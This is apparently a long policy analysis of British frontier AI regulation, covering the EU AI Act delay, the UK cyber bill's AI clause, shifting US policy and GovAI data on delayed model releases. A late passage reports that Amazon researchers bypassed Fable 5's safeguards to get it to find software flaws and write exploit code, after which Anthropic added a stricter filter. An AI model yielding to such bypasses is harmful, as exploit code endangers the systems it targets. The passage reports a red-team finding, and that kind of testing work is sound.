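The example also leaves out rivals, rising construction costs and the grid queue, which are further reasons for the company to build early. The strict rules it assumes are also far harsher than the testing duty ministers described, so the calculations have little bearing on most data centres. They are more relevant to a developer deciding whether to build something specifically for the British market, since a rule there could take away a larger share of the project's earnings.

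### A delay with dates

The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. These duties are separate from those on developers of general-purpose models. They were due to start in August 2026 for most uses, and in August 2027 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

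This is close to a dated postponement, a delay that fixes both the new date and the content of the rules. Affected companies know the duties will come, because the Act is already law, and they can read most of what it will require. But they still lacked the technical standards that explain in detail how to comply, and the main official reason for the delay was that those standards were late.

If the company in the example learned today that the strict rules would certainly start in three years, the project would be worth £102.4 million, and the company would build it. If the same rules started immediately, it would never build. Only projects that open before the rules start benefit from the delay. One that opened on the day they started would be worth £90 million, and nobody would build it. A postponement with a fixed end date therefore brings some projects forward and allows others that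 would never have been built, but it does not make the jurisdiction more attractive once the rules start.

Announcing the date of a decision is much less useful if the government doesn't also say what it will decide, because the announcement then creates the pause that Stokey described.

The EU took a year to settle its dates, an experience not very different from Britain's. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause, complaining that the rules were unclear and overlapped. The Commission ruled out a pause within days, then proposed one in November. Its first version would have started the duties some months after the Commission declared the standards ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The European Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters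 Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. Until then, a company that had not prepared risked missing that deadline if the amendment was delayed.

The companies that signed the letter got most of what they had asked for, but companies that had already paid to comply did worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company spent €10 million preparing for August 2026 and now spends €2 million a year on staff to keep its compliance up to date, while a rival bet on a delay and spent nothing. Over the extra sixteen months, the first company pays €2.7 million in running costs. Spending the €10 million early costs it another €1.4 million at a 10% discount rate, so it ends up about €4 million worse off than its rival.

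Not all of that is wasted. According to Business Quarter, large organisations increasingly ask technology suppliers for evidence about security, model behaviour and data handling before they let AI tools near sensitive information, and a company that has prepared can provide it. But both companies have learned that a European deadline may move at the last minute. As December 2027 approaches, more companies will be tempted to put off preparing in the hope of another delay, much as the wind farm investors in Fabrizio's study held back in states that had repealed an earlier reform. Even a postponement with a fixed new date reduces a government's credibility, and a second one would reduce it much more.

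### What companies have asked for in Britain

British complaints are mostly about the lack of rules to plan for. Lord Holmes, who has campaigned for an AI bill for years, argues in the one-page paper *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* (2026) that a decade without AI legislation has left innovators and investors, among others, without clarity, consistency or coherence. His complaint is about AI law in general, most of which would not concern frontier developers.

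OpenAI's position is more interesting because it would have to obey the rules. Business Quarter reported in September 2026 that the company backed binding British requirements for the few organisations developing the most capable models. That fits the theory, since a narrow law with known terms would protect OpenAI from a vaguer and wider one. The law would also be a small burden for the company, which had already agreed in 2023 to submit its models for evaluation, and it would bind competitors that might be less willing. OpenAI's support is decent evidence that a frontier law would not drive it away. It is much weaker evidence on whether the lack of a law has held back investment, and OpenAI did not need a safety law to resume its paused British data centres.

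The delay has changed less for companies that only use AI. Banks, hospitals and employers must follow existing law on privacy, discrimination and safety whether or not Parliament passes a frontier bill.

### The cyber bill

While the frontier bill stalled, the government considered using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in Parliament, to address AI risks. The bill updates the security rules for some digital service providers and for operators of essential services, in sectors such as energy, health, transport and drinking water. On 12 October 2026 Narayan told MPs that the government was considering how to strengthen it against AI cyber attacks and against loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction. He wanted organisations to identify and report near misses, and the authorities to understand AI incidents well enough to prevent the next one.

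The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, and that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. Secondary legislation means regulations that ministers write later under powers in an Act. Parliament can normally accept or reject these regulations but not change them.

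Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. On this reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to test their models and punish those that refuse. The bill could reach foreign developers through their customers, because if an energy company or data centre uses a model, both the model and its developer could count under the bill as a "critical supplier".

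Smith, a critic of the clause, describes the most that ministers could do with it, while the official account describes what they intend to do. Investors have to consider both, because later ministers will inherit the powers. The broad reading also seems to conflict with Reynolds's refusal to make pre-release testing a legal duty. The two are compatible if the government would only order tests of models that essential services rely on, after release or after an incident. But a developer's lawyer could not tell from the interview whether that is the government's view.

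The rest of the bill also covers organisations that the promised frontier law would not have regulated. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) lists data centre operators among those who would have to warn affected customers after a serious incident. Regulated organisations would have to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning of an incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours, including for some incidents that had not yet disrupted any service. Running a reporting process costs little compared with a £1 billion building, so this should not deter investors.

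The bill is nearly finished. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, the day after Reynolds's interview.

### Whether the new powers add to the doubt

Investors will soon know that ministers have some power over AI used in essential services. But the clause leaves the content and date of any requirements to regulations that have not been published. An unused power resembles the random-date case above, with p as the chance that ministers act in any given year. That chance may be higher than it was for the frontier bill, because regulations need far less parliamentary time than a new Act.

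Smith mainly objects to the procedure. The government introduced the clause at the last stage when peers could make substantial amendments, and Smith expected a single day's debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. The later Commons stage gave MPs another chance, but by then the two Houses were debating only each other's changes. Smith also fears that friction of this kind will delay British access to new models, a concern covered in "Access to foreign AI models".

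Industry had made a similar complaint about the rest of the bill months before the AI clause existed. In February, techUK, the technology industry's trade body, warned in its *Briefing on the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) that the bill left substantial detail to secondary legislation and guidance, and that this detail would determine whether the rules were clear and proportionate. In evidence to MPs, techUK added that the lack of information created ambiguity for industry. The AI clause also leaves detail until later, on a subject where companies have even less idea what regulators might want.

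The government's answer is partly that it will consult, and Narayan promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. The promise is less convincing because the government tabled the clause a week later, but it has yet to consult on the regulations, which will contain the practical details. Ministers also present the whole regime as narrow. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* reports that a minister told MPs "We regulate only where we must" when introducing the bill, before anyone had added AI to it.

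A better argument for leaving the details until later is that any threshold Parliament wrote into an Act in 2026, such as an amount of computing power, might be out of date by 2028, and ministers can change regulations much faster than Parliament can change an Act. That is a good reason to leave the thresholds to regulations. It is a weaker reason to leave open what ministers may order a developer above the threshold to do, and those powers determine how bad a bad outcome could be.

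techUK's proposed remedy would deal with much of this. It asked for safeguards in the Act itself on how ministers will set the criteria in later regulations. For AI, Parliament could add a list of the orders that ministers may give a developer and a maximum penalty, and it could require a minimum period between publishing a regulation and enforcing it. By Bernanke's reasoning, the upper limit would do the most good. The notice period would turn an open-ended power into something closer to a series of dated decisions.

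Even then, investors would not know all the rules they might face. The government is consulting separately on AI resilience powers, and Narayan called the October measures "just the first steps". A taskforce under Lord Vallance, which reports to the prime minister, runs the wider programme. Britain has therefore stopped promising one frontier law and started work on several smaller sets of powers, each with its own timetable. This approach probably worries investors less than a single strict Act would, but it is harder to follow. Reynolds's refusal in December covered only one of the duties that might result.

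## Waiting for United States policy to settle

One of the three arguments for delay is that Britain should first see what the United States does. That could make sense if American policy were about to settle, but between January 2025 and December 2026 the federal government reversed itself more than once, Congress passed no frontier AI law, and three states passed their own.

### What Britain would have been matching

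Joe Biden's order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), was the main federal policy on frontier models when Labour won the 2024 election. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to a legal note on Mondaq (2026). Part of it survived in American state bills, whose high computing thresholds CSIS traces back to the order. But a British government that wanted to match Washington in February 2025 had no federal policy on frontier models to copy.

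Trump then moved against state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on such laws by 99 votes to 1, and in December Trump tried to get a similar result by executive order. The order (Federal Register, 2025) directs the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" ones, and states with laws on the list would lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law that would override conflicting state rules, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI.

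A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and states kept passing AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that same month. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), but that law concerns discrimination by algorithms.

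In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the checks he had in mind for such models to drug approval. On 14 May the newsletter writer Jordamøn (2026), in *LLMs on Lockdown*, described Washington as moving towards mandatory evaluation.

About a week later Trump postponed signing an order on the subject, worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, blamed industry lobbying, though he added that much of Trump's own movement favours regulating AI. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026),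 by the lobbying firm BGR, found little difference from the earlier drafts except that the government would have 30 days to review a model instead of 90. It also notes that the industry still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory.

### Whether the June order compels review

In the Lords debate of 4 June 2026, Baroness Alexander described the order as "compelling" developers to submit new frontier models and asked whether Britain would require testing before release "as the US has now done". Lord Taylor wanted the British version to be "mandatory, not voluntary", according to Hansard.

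Taylor was right that the order is voluntary. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells officials to design "a voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" give the government access to their models for up to 30 days. The next clause adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. (Taylor did mix up two parts of the order. The "clearinghouse" he wanted Britain to copy coordinates the repair of software flaws, and the vetting of models is in a separate section.)

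Alexander's mistake matters because a British testing duty would have gone beyond US federal policy instead of matching it. In June 2026, Britain's existing policy, under which developers gave AISI access by agreement, matched the US text most closely.

The American framework is also narrower than the British plan. It applies to models with advanced cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models qualify. Parliament could not write a classified threshold into an Act even if the NSA shared it with British officials. Contrary to most press accounts, the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be some time before its public release.

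American developers may have less choice than the order's text implies. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" and describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that by 10 July the government had approved the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their wide release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions since April amount to a de facto licensing regime. Ten days after the order, for instance, the government used export controls to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models (discussed in "Access to foreign AI models").

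Both descriptions can be true. The clause against mandatory licensing limits only what that section of the order authorises, so officials can still use other powers against a developer that declines the invitation. A country following the United States must therefore choose between matching the text and matching the practice. Britain could match the text by doing nothing, but it would need some power to delay a release to match the practice. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) quotes the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer as complaining of "far too much confusion" over the vetting process.

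### Calls for a federal law

Congress could settle the matter with a statute, and its members drafted many bills in 2026. In early June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have blocked state laws on model development for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the draft, Trump's order and the passage of the Illinois bill all came within a few weeks of each other.

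Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Larger developers would have greater duties, and one of the sponsors said the bill would cover only a handful of companies (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). According to a statement on Capitol Releases, they had narrowed the override of state law and sharpened the auditing rules over seven weeks of consultation.

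On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for more government oversight. Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", and the Speaker of the House mostly deferred to him (Associated Press, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was more receptive and was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing that week. By then, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026).

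Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Two weeks after the vote, three House members published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. They were still collecting comments on the legislative text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

| Proposal in Congress | Main duties and powers | Effect on state frontier laws |
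|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026) | Published safety frameworks, independent audits, incident reports | One national standard replaces state rules on the same subjects |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Duty of care for AI companies; government can block unsafe models | Federal law overrides them |
| SAFE AI Act (outline, November 2026) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks; emergency power to stop dangerous models | States can adopt stricter rules |

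All three would put binding duties on frontier developers, so Congress seems to be moving towards rules of some kind. They differ on how far the government could go to stop a model and whether the state laws would remain in force, which are the points a British drafter would most need to know.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors must then reintroduce it. Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Athena Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could bring a federal standard. That seems about right, but agencies would probably need another year or two to write rules before developers knew what the standard required.

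### Taking on the leader's uncertainty

A government that waits for another to set policy adds the other's delay to its own. Suppose American policy has a 25% chance of settling each year, and Britain then has a 50% chance each year of passing a matching law. On average, American policy would take four years to settle and the British law would take two more, so investors would wait six years to learn the British rules. If Britain decided for itself, with the same 50% chance each year, they would wait two years on average.

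American developers face uncertainty about federal rules whatever Britain does. If they could be sure that Britain would copy those rules, they would have one set to predict instead of two. But British ministers have never promised to do so, so investors have to guess both what Washington will do and how much of it London will adopt. A promise to introduce any federal testing duty in Britain within six months would remove the second uncertainty, but it would let Congress decide what British law required and leave Britain without a law until Congress passed one.

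Keeping in step also means choosing which American rules to match. Federal vetting of frontier models is voluntary, but state laws, including California's SB 53, already bind the same developers. In December 2026 Britain could therefore have matched some part of the United States either by passing a disclosure law or by refusing to legislate. If Britain copied the state laws, Congress might override the originals a year later.

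Even apparent agreement in America can be short-lived. CSIS, analyzing developments up to June 2026, concluded that support had faded for a "kill switch" requirement, which would oblige developers to be able to shut a model down completely. California's vetoed SB 1047 included one, but none of the newer bills CSIS examined in four states did. In September John Kennedy, a Republican senator, said he would propose a federal kill switch requirement.

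American politics also affects British investment directly. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* connects the fall to the new Congress. Elections change expectations about taxes and much else, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to AI rules. But an American company deciding whether to build in Britain will worry about Congress first, and British law cannot remove that concern.

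### The case for waiting

Waiting has value for a government, as it does for a company. A law is partly irreversible, because amending it takes parliamentary time and companies will have built their compliance systems around it. A government that waits keeps the chance to write the law once, with better information.

If British ministers had introduced their bill before Christmas 2024, as they planned, Trump's repeal of the nearest American equivalent would have followed a few weeks later. Every difference between the two countries' rules would then have been a burden that only Britain had chosen. Alexander told the Lords that Rishi Sunak, the former Conservative prime minister, had recently advised against being a first mover.

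Even small differences between rules can raise compliance costs. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while deadlines in California and the EU vary with the incident's severity. A company that sells in all three places has to run several reporting systems. If Britain legislates last, it can adopt whichever deadline has become standard.

A country that waits can also learn from the mistakes of those that regulate first. CSIS describes the American states as test beds for AI policy. After a year or two of outside evaluation in Illinois, Britain could see whether evaluators find anything useful, how much they cost and whether they delay releases. But this is a weak reason to wait for Washington, because Britain would get that information whether or not Congress passes a federal law.

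The trade argument is harder to assess. A British testing duty would fall almost entirely on American companies, and an administration that set up a task force to challenge its own states' AI laws might well object to a foreign one. The task force cannot challenge a British law in court, so any pressure would probably come through trade. Lord Young, the Conservative peer, wanted to build common AI rules into trade agreements, starting with the United States. This would give investors unusually durable rules, because a trade agreement is harder to change than an Act, but for the same reason it would be a mistake to sign one while American policy is unsettled. Young also wants the rules to rest on the First Amendment, the American guarantee of free speech, which has little to do with security risks such as a model hacking a power station.

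Finally, a mid-sized state has little influence alone. Lord Markham, another Conservative, argued that unless every country and every terrorist group accepts the same rules, Britain would only be restricting itself. This is true of terrorists and foreign armies but less true of the companies that would have to obey the law, since most of them want to sell in Britain. Britain probably has the most influence before Congress acts, because American drafters could borrow from a British law that was already working in 2027.

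Public opinion does not settle the question either. Lord Clement-Jones cited polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, in which 48% of respondents rejected lighter rules to keep pace with other countries. The rest accepted them or had no firm view.

### When waiting is worth it

A simple rule helps to compare these arguments. Suppose a state can pass its law now or a year from now. If it legislates now, it gets a year's benefit from having rules. If American policy then settles in a form that conflicts with the new law, the state has to correct it. If it waits, it loses the year's benefit but can write a law that fits. When American policy does not settle during the year, the state has learned nothing by waiting and faces the same risk as before. Legislating now is therefore better if:

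b > q · m · c / (1 + r)

- b is the benefit of having rules for the year.
- q is the chance that American policy settles during the year.
- m is the chance that the state's law then turns out not to match.
- c is the cost of correcting it.
- r is the yearly discount rate, which appears because the state would pay for the correction a year later.

Let b be £15 million, m 40%, c £50 million and r 10%. If American policy is certain to settle within the year, the expected cost of correction is 0.4 × £50 million, or £20 million, which is worth £18.2 million today. This is more than £15 million, so the state should wait. If the chance of settling is only 25%, the figure falls to £4.5 million and the state should legislate. If the law costs little enough to amend, the state should legislate even when American policy is certain to settle within the year.

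| Chance that US policy settles this year (q) | Cost of correcting the law (c) | Expected cost of legislating early | Better choice if b is £15m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £50m | £18.2m | Wait |
| 25% | £50m | £4.5m | Legislate |
| 100% | £20m | £7.3m | Legislate |
| 25% | £20m | £1.8m | Legislate |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured b, which depends on how much harm a frontier law would prevent, and someone who thinks the law would do no good should not pass it in any year. But the rule does show how confident a government must be before it waits. With a £50 million correction cost, waiting is better only if the chance of American policy settling within the year is above 82.5%.

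Ministers could reasonably have been that confident at the end of 2024, when Trump had just won and they could expect to learn his policy within about three months. On the same numbers, waiting that long would have cost £3.75 million in lost benefit and avoided an expected correction cost of £19.5 million. By the end of 2026, American policy had not settled in either of the two previous years, and the next Congress and the president will belong to different parties. Putting the chance that it settles in 2027 above 80% seems hard to justify, and 25% looks more realistic.

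The losses from waiting also accumulate. If United States policy has a 25% chance of settling each year and the state waits until it does, the benefits it gives up are worth £47 million today on average, while the correction costs it avoids are worth £14 million. A government can easily miss this, because each year it seems to be choosing a delay of only one more year.

If trade retaliation cost Britain £10 million a year, the net benefit of having the law would drop to £5 million, and legislating would only just be better than waiting at a 25% chance. But if retaliation would last until the United States had similar rules, it would be just as expensive next year. That would be a reason to have no law until Congress passes one, which is a more honest description of what some ministers seem to want than "waiting for clarity".

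The rule probably overstates the cost of legislating early in one way, because a state does not have to correct every mismatch. Suppose British and American tests differ slightly and the difference costs six developers £500,000 a year each. At a 10% discount rate, the total cost has a present value of £30 million, so it would make no sense to spend £50 million removing the difference. The rule also leaves out any influence an early law has on other countries, which would add to b.

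### Laws that are cheaper to correct

A government can reduce the chance of a mismatch by adopting only duties that most frontier rules already share. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including American state bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal by Anthropic. All of them require developers to write a safety framework, assess the risks of their models, reduce those risks and publish the framework in some form. They differ more in which companies and dangers they cover. The EU's code includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, for example, while the American bills focus on weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed with little human control and, in most cases, loss of control over AI.

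If a British law contained only the four shared duties and used the American list of dangers, the chance of a mismatch might be 10% instead of 40%. The expected cost of legislating early would then be £4.5 million, even if the Americans were certain to decide within the year. But such a law would leave out government testing, which was the main point of the 2024 plan and the subject on which American rules differ most.

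Parliament could keep the testing duty and accept American tests in its place. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, had agreements with five developers by May 2026 and had completed more than 40 evaluations. A British law could provide that a developer meets its duty if CAISI has tested the model for the same dangers and AISI receives the results. If CAISI stopped testing, the duty to submit models to AISI would apply again automatically, so Parliament would not need to amend the law each time American policy changed. Developers would face little extra cost while CAISI was testing.

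Relying on American tests depends on the Americans sharing what they find. The NSA's benchmarks are classified and cover only cyber abilities, so they could not replace a test of whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Britain would also rely on the judgement of American testers for any test that AISI did not repeat. A sensible version would let AISI ask for its own access when the American results were missing or incomplete, though developers would then be less certain that one test was enough.

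The simplest way to make a law easy to correct is to leave the details to secondary legislation. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, has gone further, proposing that AISI advise on whether AI designed by AI is safe to use and that ministers act on its advice, if necessary through "Henry VIII powers" to amend Acts of Parliament by regulation. Clement-Jones has warned of a Henry VIII "power grab" in the Regulating for Growth Bill.

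Investors object that nobody can rely on a rule ministers can easily change. The objection is serious, because the government reduces the cost of its own mistakes by making the future less predictable for companies. In the example above, suppose a flexible law deters £5 million of investment a year. The net benefit falls to £10 million, which still exceeds the £7.3 million expected cost when American policy is certain to settle. If the law deters £8 million, the net benefit is £7 million and waiting is slightly better. At a 25% chance of American policy settling, legislating is better in both cases.

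Parliament can avoid much of this conflict by making the law easier to loosen than to tighten. Ministers could reduce a developer's duties by regulation, or accept a foreign test in their place, but they would need a new Act to add duties. Investors would have no reason to wait for ministers' decisions, because those decisions could only lighten the rules.

The risk then falls on safety, because ministers under pressure from Washington could use the same power to remove the law's substantive duties, and Parliament could not amend the regulations. Requiring AISI to publish its advice before ministers reduce any duty would at least make such changes visible. A harder problem is that models may become more dangerous than the drafters expected. Ministers would then have to go back to Parliament for stronger powers, perhaps during an emergency.

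## Access to foreign AI models

Even a law that ministers can easily correct would benefit Britain little if developers stopped selling their models there. Reynolds rejected a testing duty in his BBC interview of 6 December 2026 mainly because he feared this would happen.

*UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports Reynolds's argument that the most advanced models appear first in the United States and later in China, and that legal action would be counterproductive if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. When asked whether the law could at least make companies submit their models for testing, he said the same argument applied. *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) adds his point that Britain needs capable models to deal with the security risks such models create.

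This answer treats a law to slow AI development and a testing duty as the same thing. Britain cannot slow AI development by itself, because companies do most of the work elsewhere. But a testing duty would only require a developer to let officials examine a model before selling it to British customers, wherever it built the model. The case against a testing duty therefore depends entirely on the fear that Britain would lose access to foreign models.

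British organisations mostly get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services, so a condition on release could affect many industries at once. Smith, the critic of the government's cyber clause, gives the example of a flaw that researchers found with OpenAI's tools in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. If attackers had the newest models and British defenders did not, the defenders would find such flaws later.

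Officials also worry that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if the government creates a new regulator, according to Constantin, who cites The Guardian. Presumably a developer talks more freely to researchers who cannot punish it. A law could replace the voluntary access with a legal right, but that right would probably cover only models that a company wanted to sell in Britain, and it could not make the developer's engineers helpful.

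Byrne correctly replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Foreign drug companies need British approval to sell their medicines there. The day before Reynolds's interview, MI6 head Blaise Metreweli compared AI testing with drug and aviation safety. She wanted developers to give independent researchers access to models before commercial release. But Reynolds is worried about how companies would respond, and Parliament cannot make them sell in Britain on its terms.

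The disagreement is about what developers would give up to avoid a test. Under the invented figures in "Whether safety rules themselves reduce AI investment", a developer earning $1 billion a year in Britain would have to be very averse to testing to leave over a $15.8 million bill. A late British launch seems more plausible. If a company released a new model every three months and each waited 30 days for a British test, its British customers would be one model behind for a third of the year.

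Testing a model before it is ready to launch anywhere would avoid the wait. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that AISI and other organisations tried to get around Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its general release on 9 June 2026. A legal duty to test could follow the same timetable, although a developer in a hurry would have less freedom to cut the testing short.

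### Delays across 375 releases

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), has the best evidence on how often rules keep models out of Britain. GovAI's researchers listed 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, compared each American release date with the dates in the EU and Britain, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap.

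| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, relative to the US | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay to the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days, for one web app | None |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The 71-day delay applied to the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. European developers could build software on the model from the same day as Americans. In Britain, the model leading the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking of general ability, was never delayed during the eight years.

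GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support, and three had no clear main cause. The 68 cases seem to count the EU (11% of 375, or about 41) and Britain (7%, or about 26) separately, so a model delayed in both counts twice. If regulation caused the same share of cases in Britain as overall, it delayed or blocked a little over 20 releases there in eight years, or fewer than three a year.

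The attribution may be unreliable because much of the public information about delays comes from the developers, and a company whose product is not ready may prefer to blame a regulator. The count also gives a minor image feature the same weight as a flagship model. Both problems probably make regulation look more harmful than it was. On the other hand, the count omits any product that a company never announced because its lawyers expected legal problems in Europe.

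Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the question of whether companies may train models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced more difficulty than text models, perhaps because faces and voices easily identify people. These problems have little to do with safety testing. Smith cites the 7% figure as proof that regulatory friction "is already delaying British access", but most of that friction came from data protection law, which Britain has had for years and which postponing a frontier bill would not change. There was also no sign of such a delay in public releases in early 2026.

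The EU's AI Act is a closer comparison, and GovAI found no strong evidence that it had delayed anything. That finding offers limited reassurance because the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so they covered only the last ten months of the data. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026, so companies had little reason to withhold a model because of them. Even a longer record would not fully address Reynolds's argument, because the Act does not require developers to wait for an official tester to finish before releasing a model.

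### Clearer guidance and fewer delays

Delays became less common over the period. GovAI suggests this may be because the companies changed from research groups into commercial businesses, with compliance departments and more to gain from selling everywhere. It also suggests that regulators may have helped by explaining how data protection law applies to language models, so companies no longer had to guess.

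The gap between the EU and Britain gives some support to the second reason. Britain kept a data protection law very similar to the EU's after Brexit, yet the EU had about 15 more delayed or withheld releases, even though its larger market should have given companies more reason to launch there. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules in the EU. Those two causes correspond to the cost of a rule and doubt about what it means, and the comparison cannot separate them any better than the investment studies could. A study could help separate them by checking whether delays fell soon after a regulator published its guidance, and whether they fell first in the country that published first.

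If the guidance did help, the lesson for a testing duty is fairly direct. A law that told developers which models AISI would test, for which dangers and for how long would cause fewer delays than one that left them to find out. Parliament could also set a deadline. Suppose AISI had 30 days from the day it received a model, and the developer could launch if AISI had not objected by then. The developer would know the longest possible delay in advance and could remove it altogether by handing the model over a month early. (AISI would need enough staff to finish in time, or the deadline would become a way of avoiding the test.)

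John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, draws a more cautious conclusion in Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. He thinks policymakers should consider delayed access a drawback when they design AI rules. That advice is sensible and compatible with passing a law.

### The American cut-off of June 2026

GovAI's data end in May 2026. Within two weeks, British users lost Anthropic's two most advanced models because of a decision in Washington.

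Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees because American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

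The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available, so British firms lost the newest tools but could still use AI.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what led to the order. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the danger was small, but the experiment is simple enough for others to repeat. If the results are right, the United States withdrew a product used around the world over a capability that older products already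 had.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General release | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Approved for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Access restored |

The controls lasted 18 days. When they began to loosen, Americans regained access first. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the original ban had also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries. On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing wider access with the government for its other partners, including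 those abroad.

Anthropic restored access to the models partly by changing them. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. It also promised the US government earlier access to powerful models, quicker warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government testing. The stricter filter applied to British customers too, although their government had no part in the decision.

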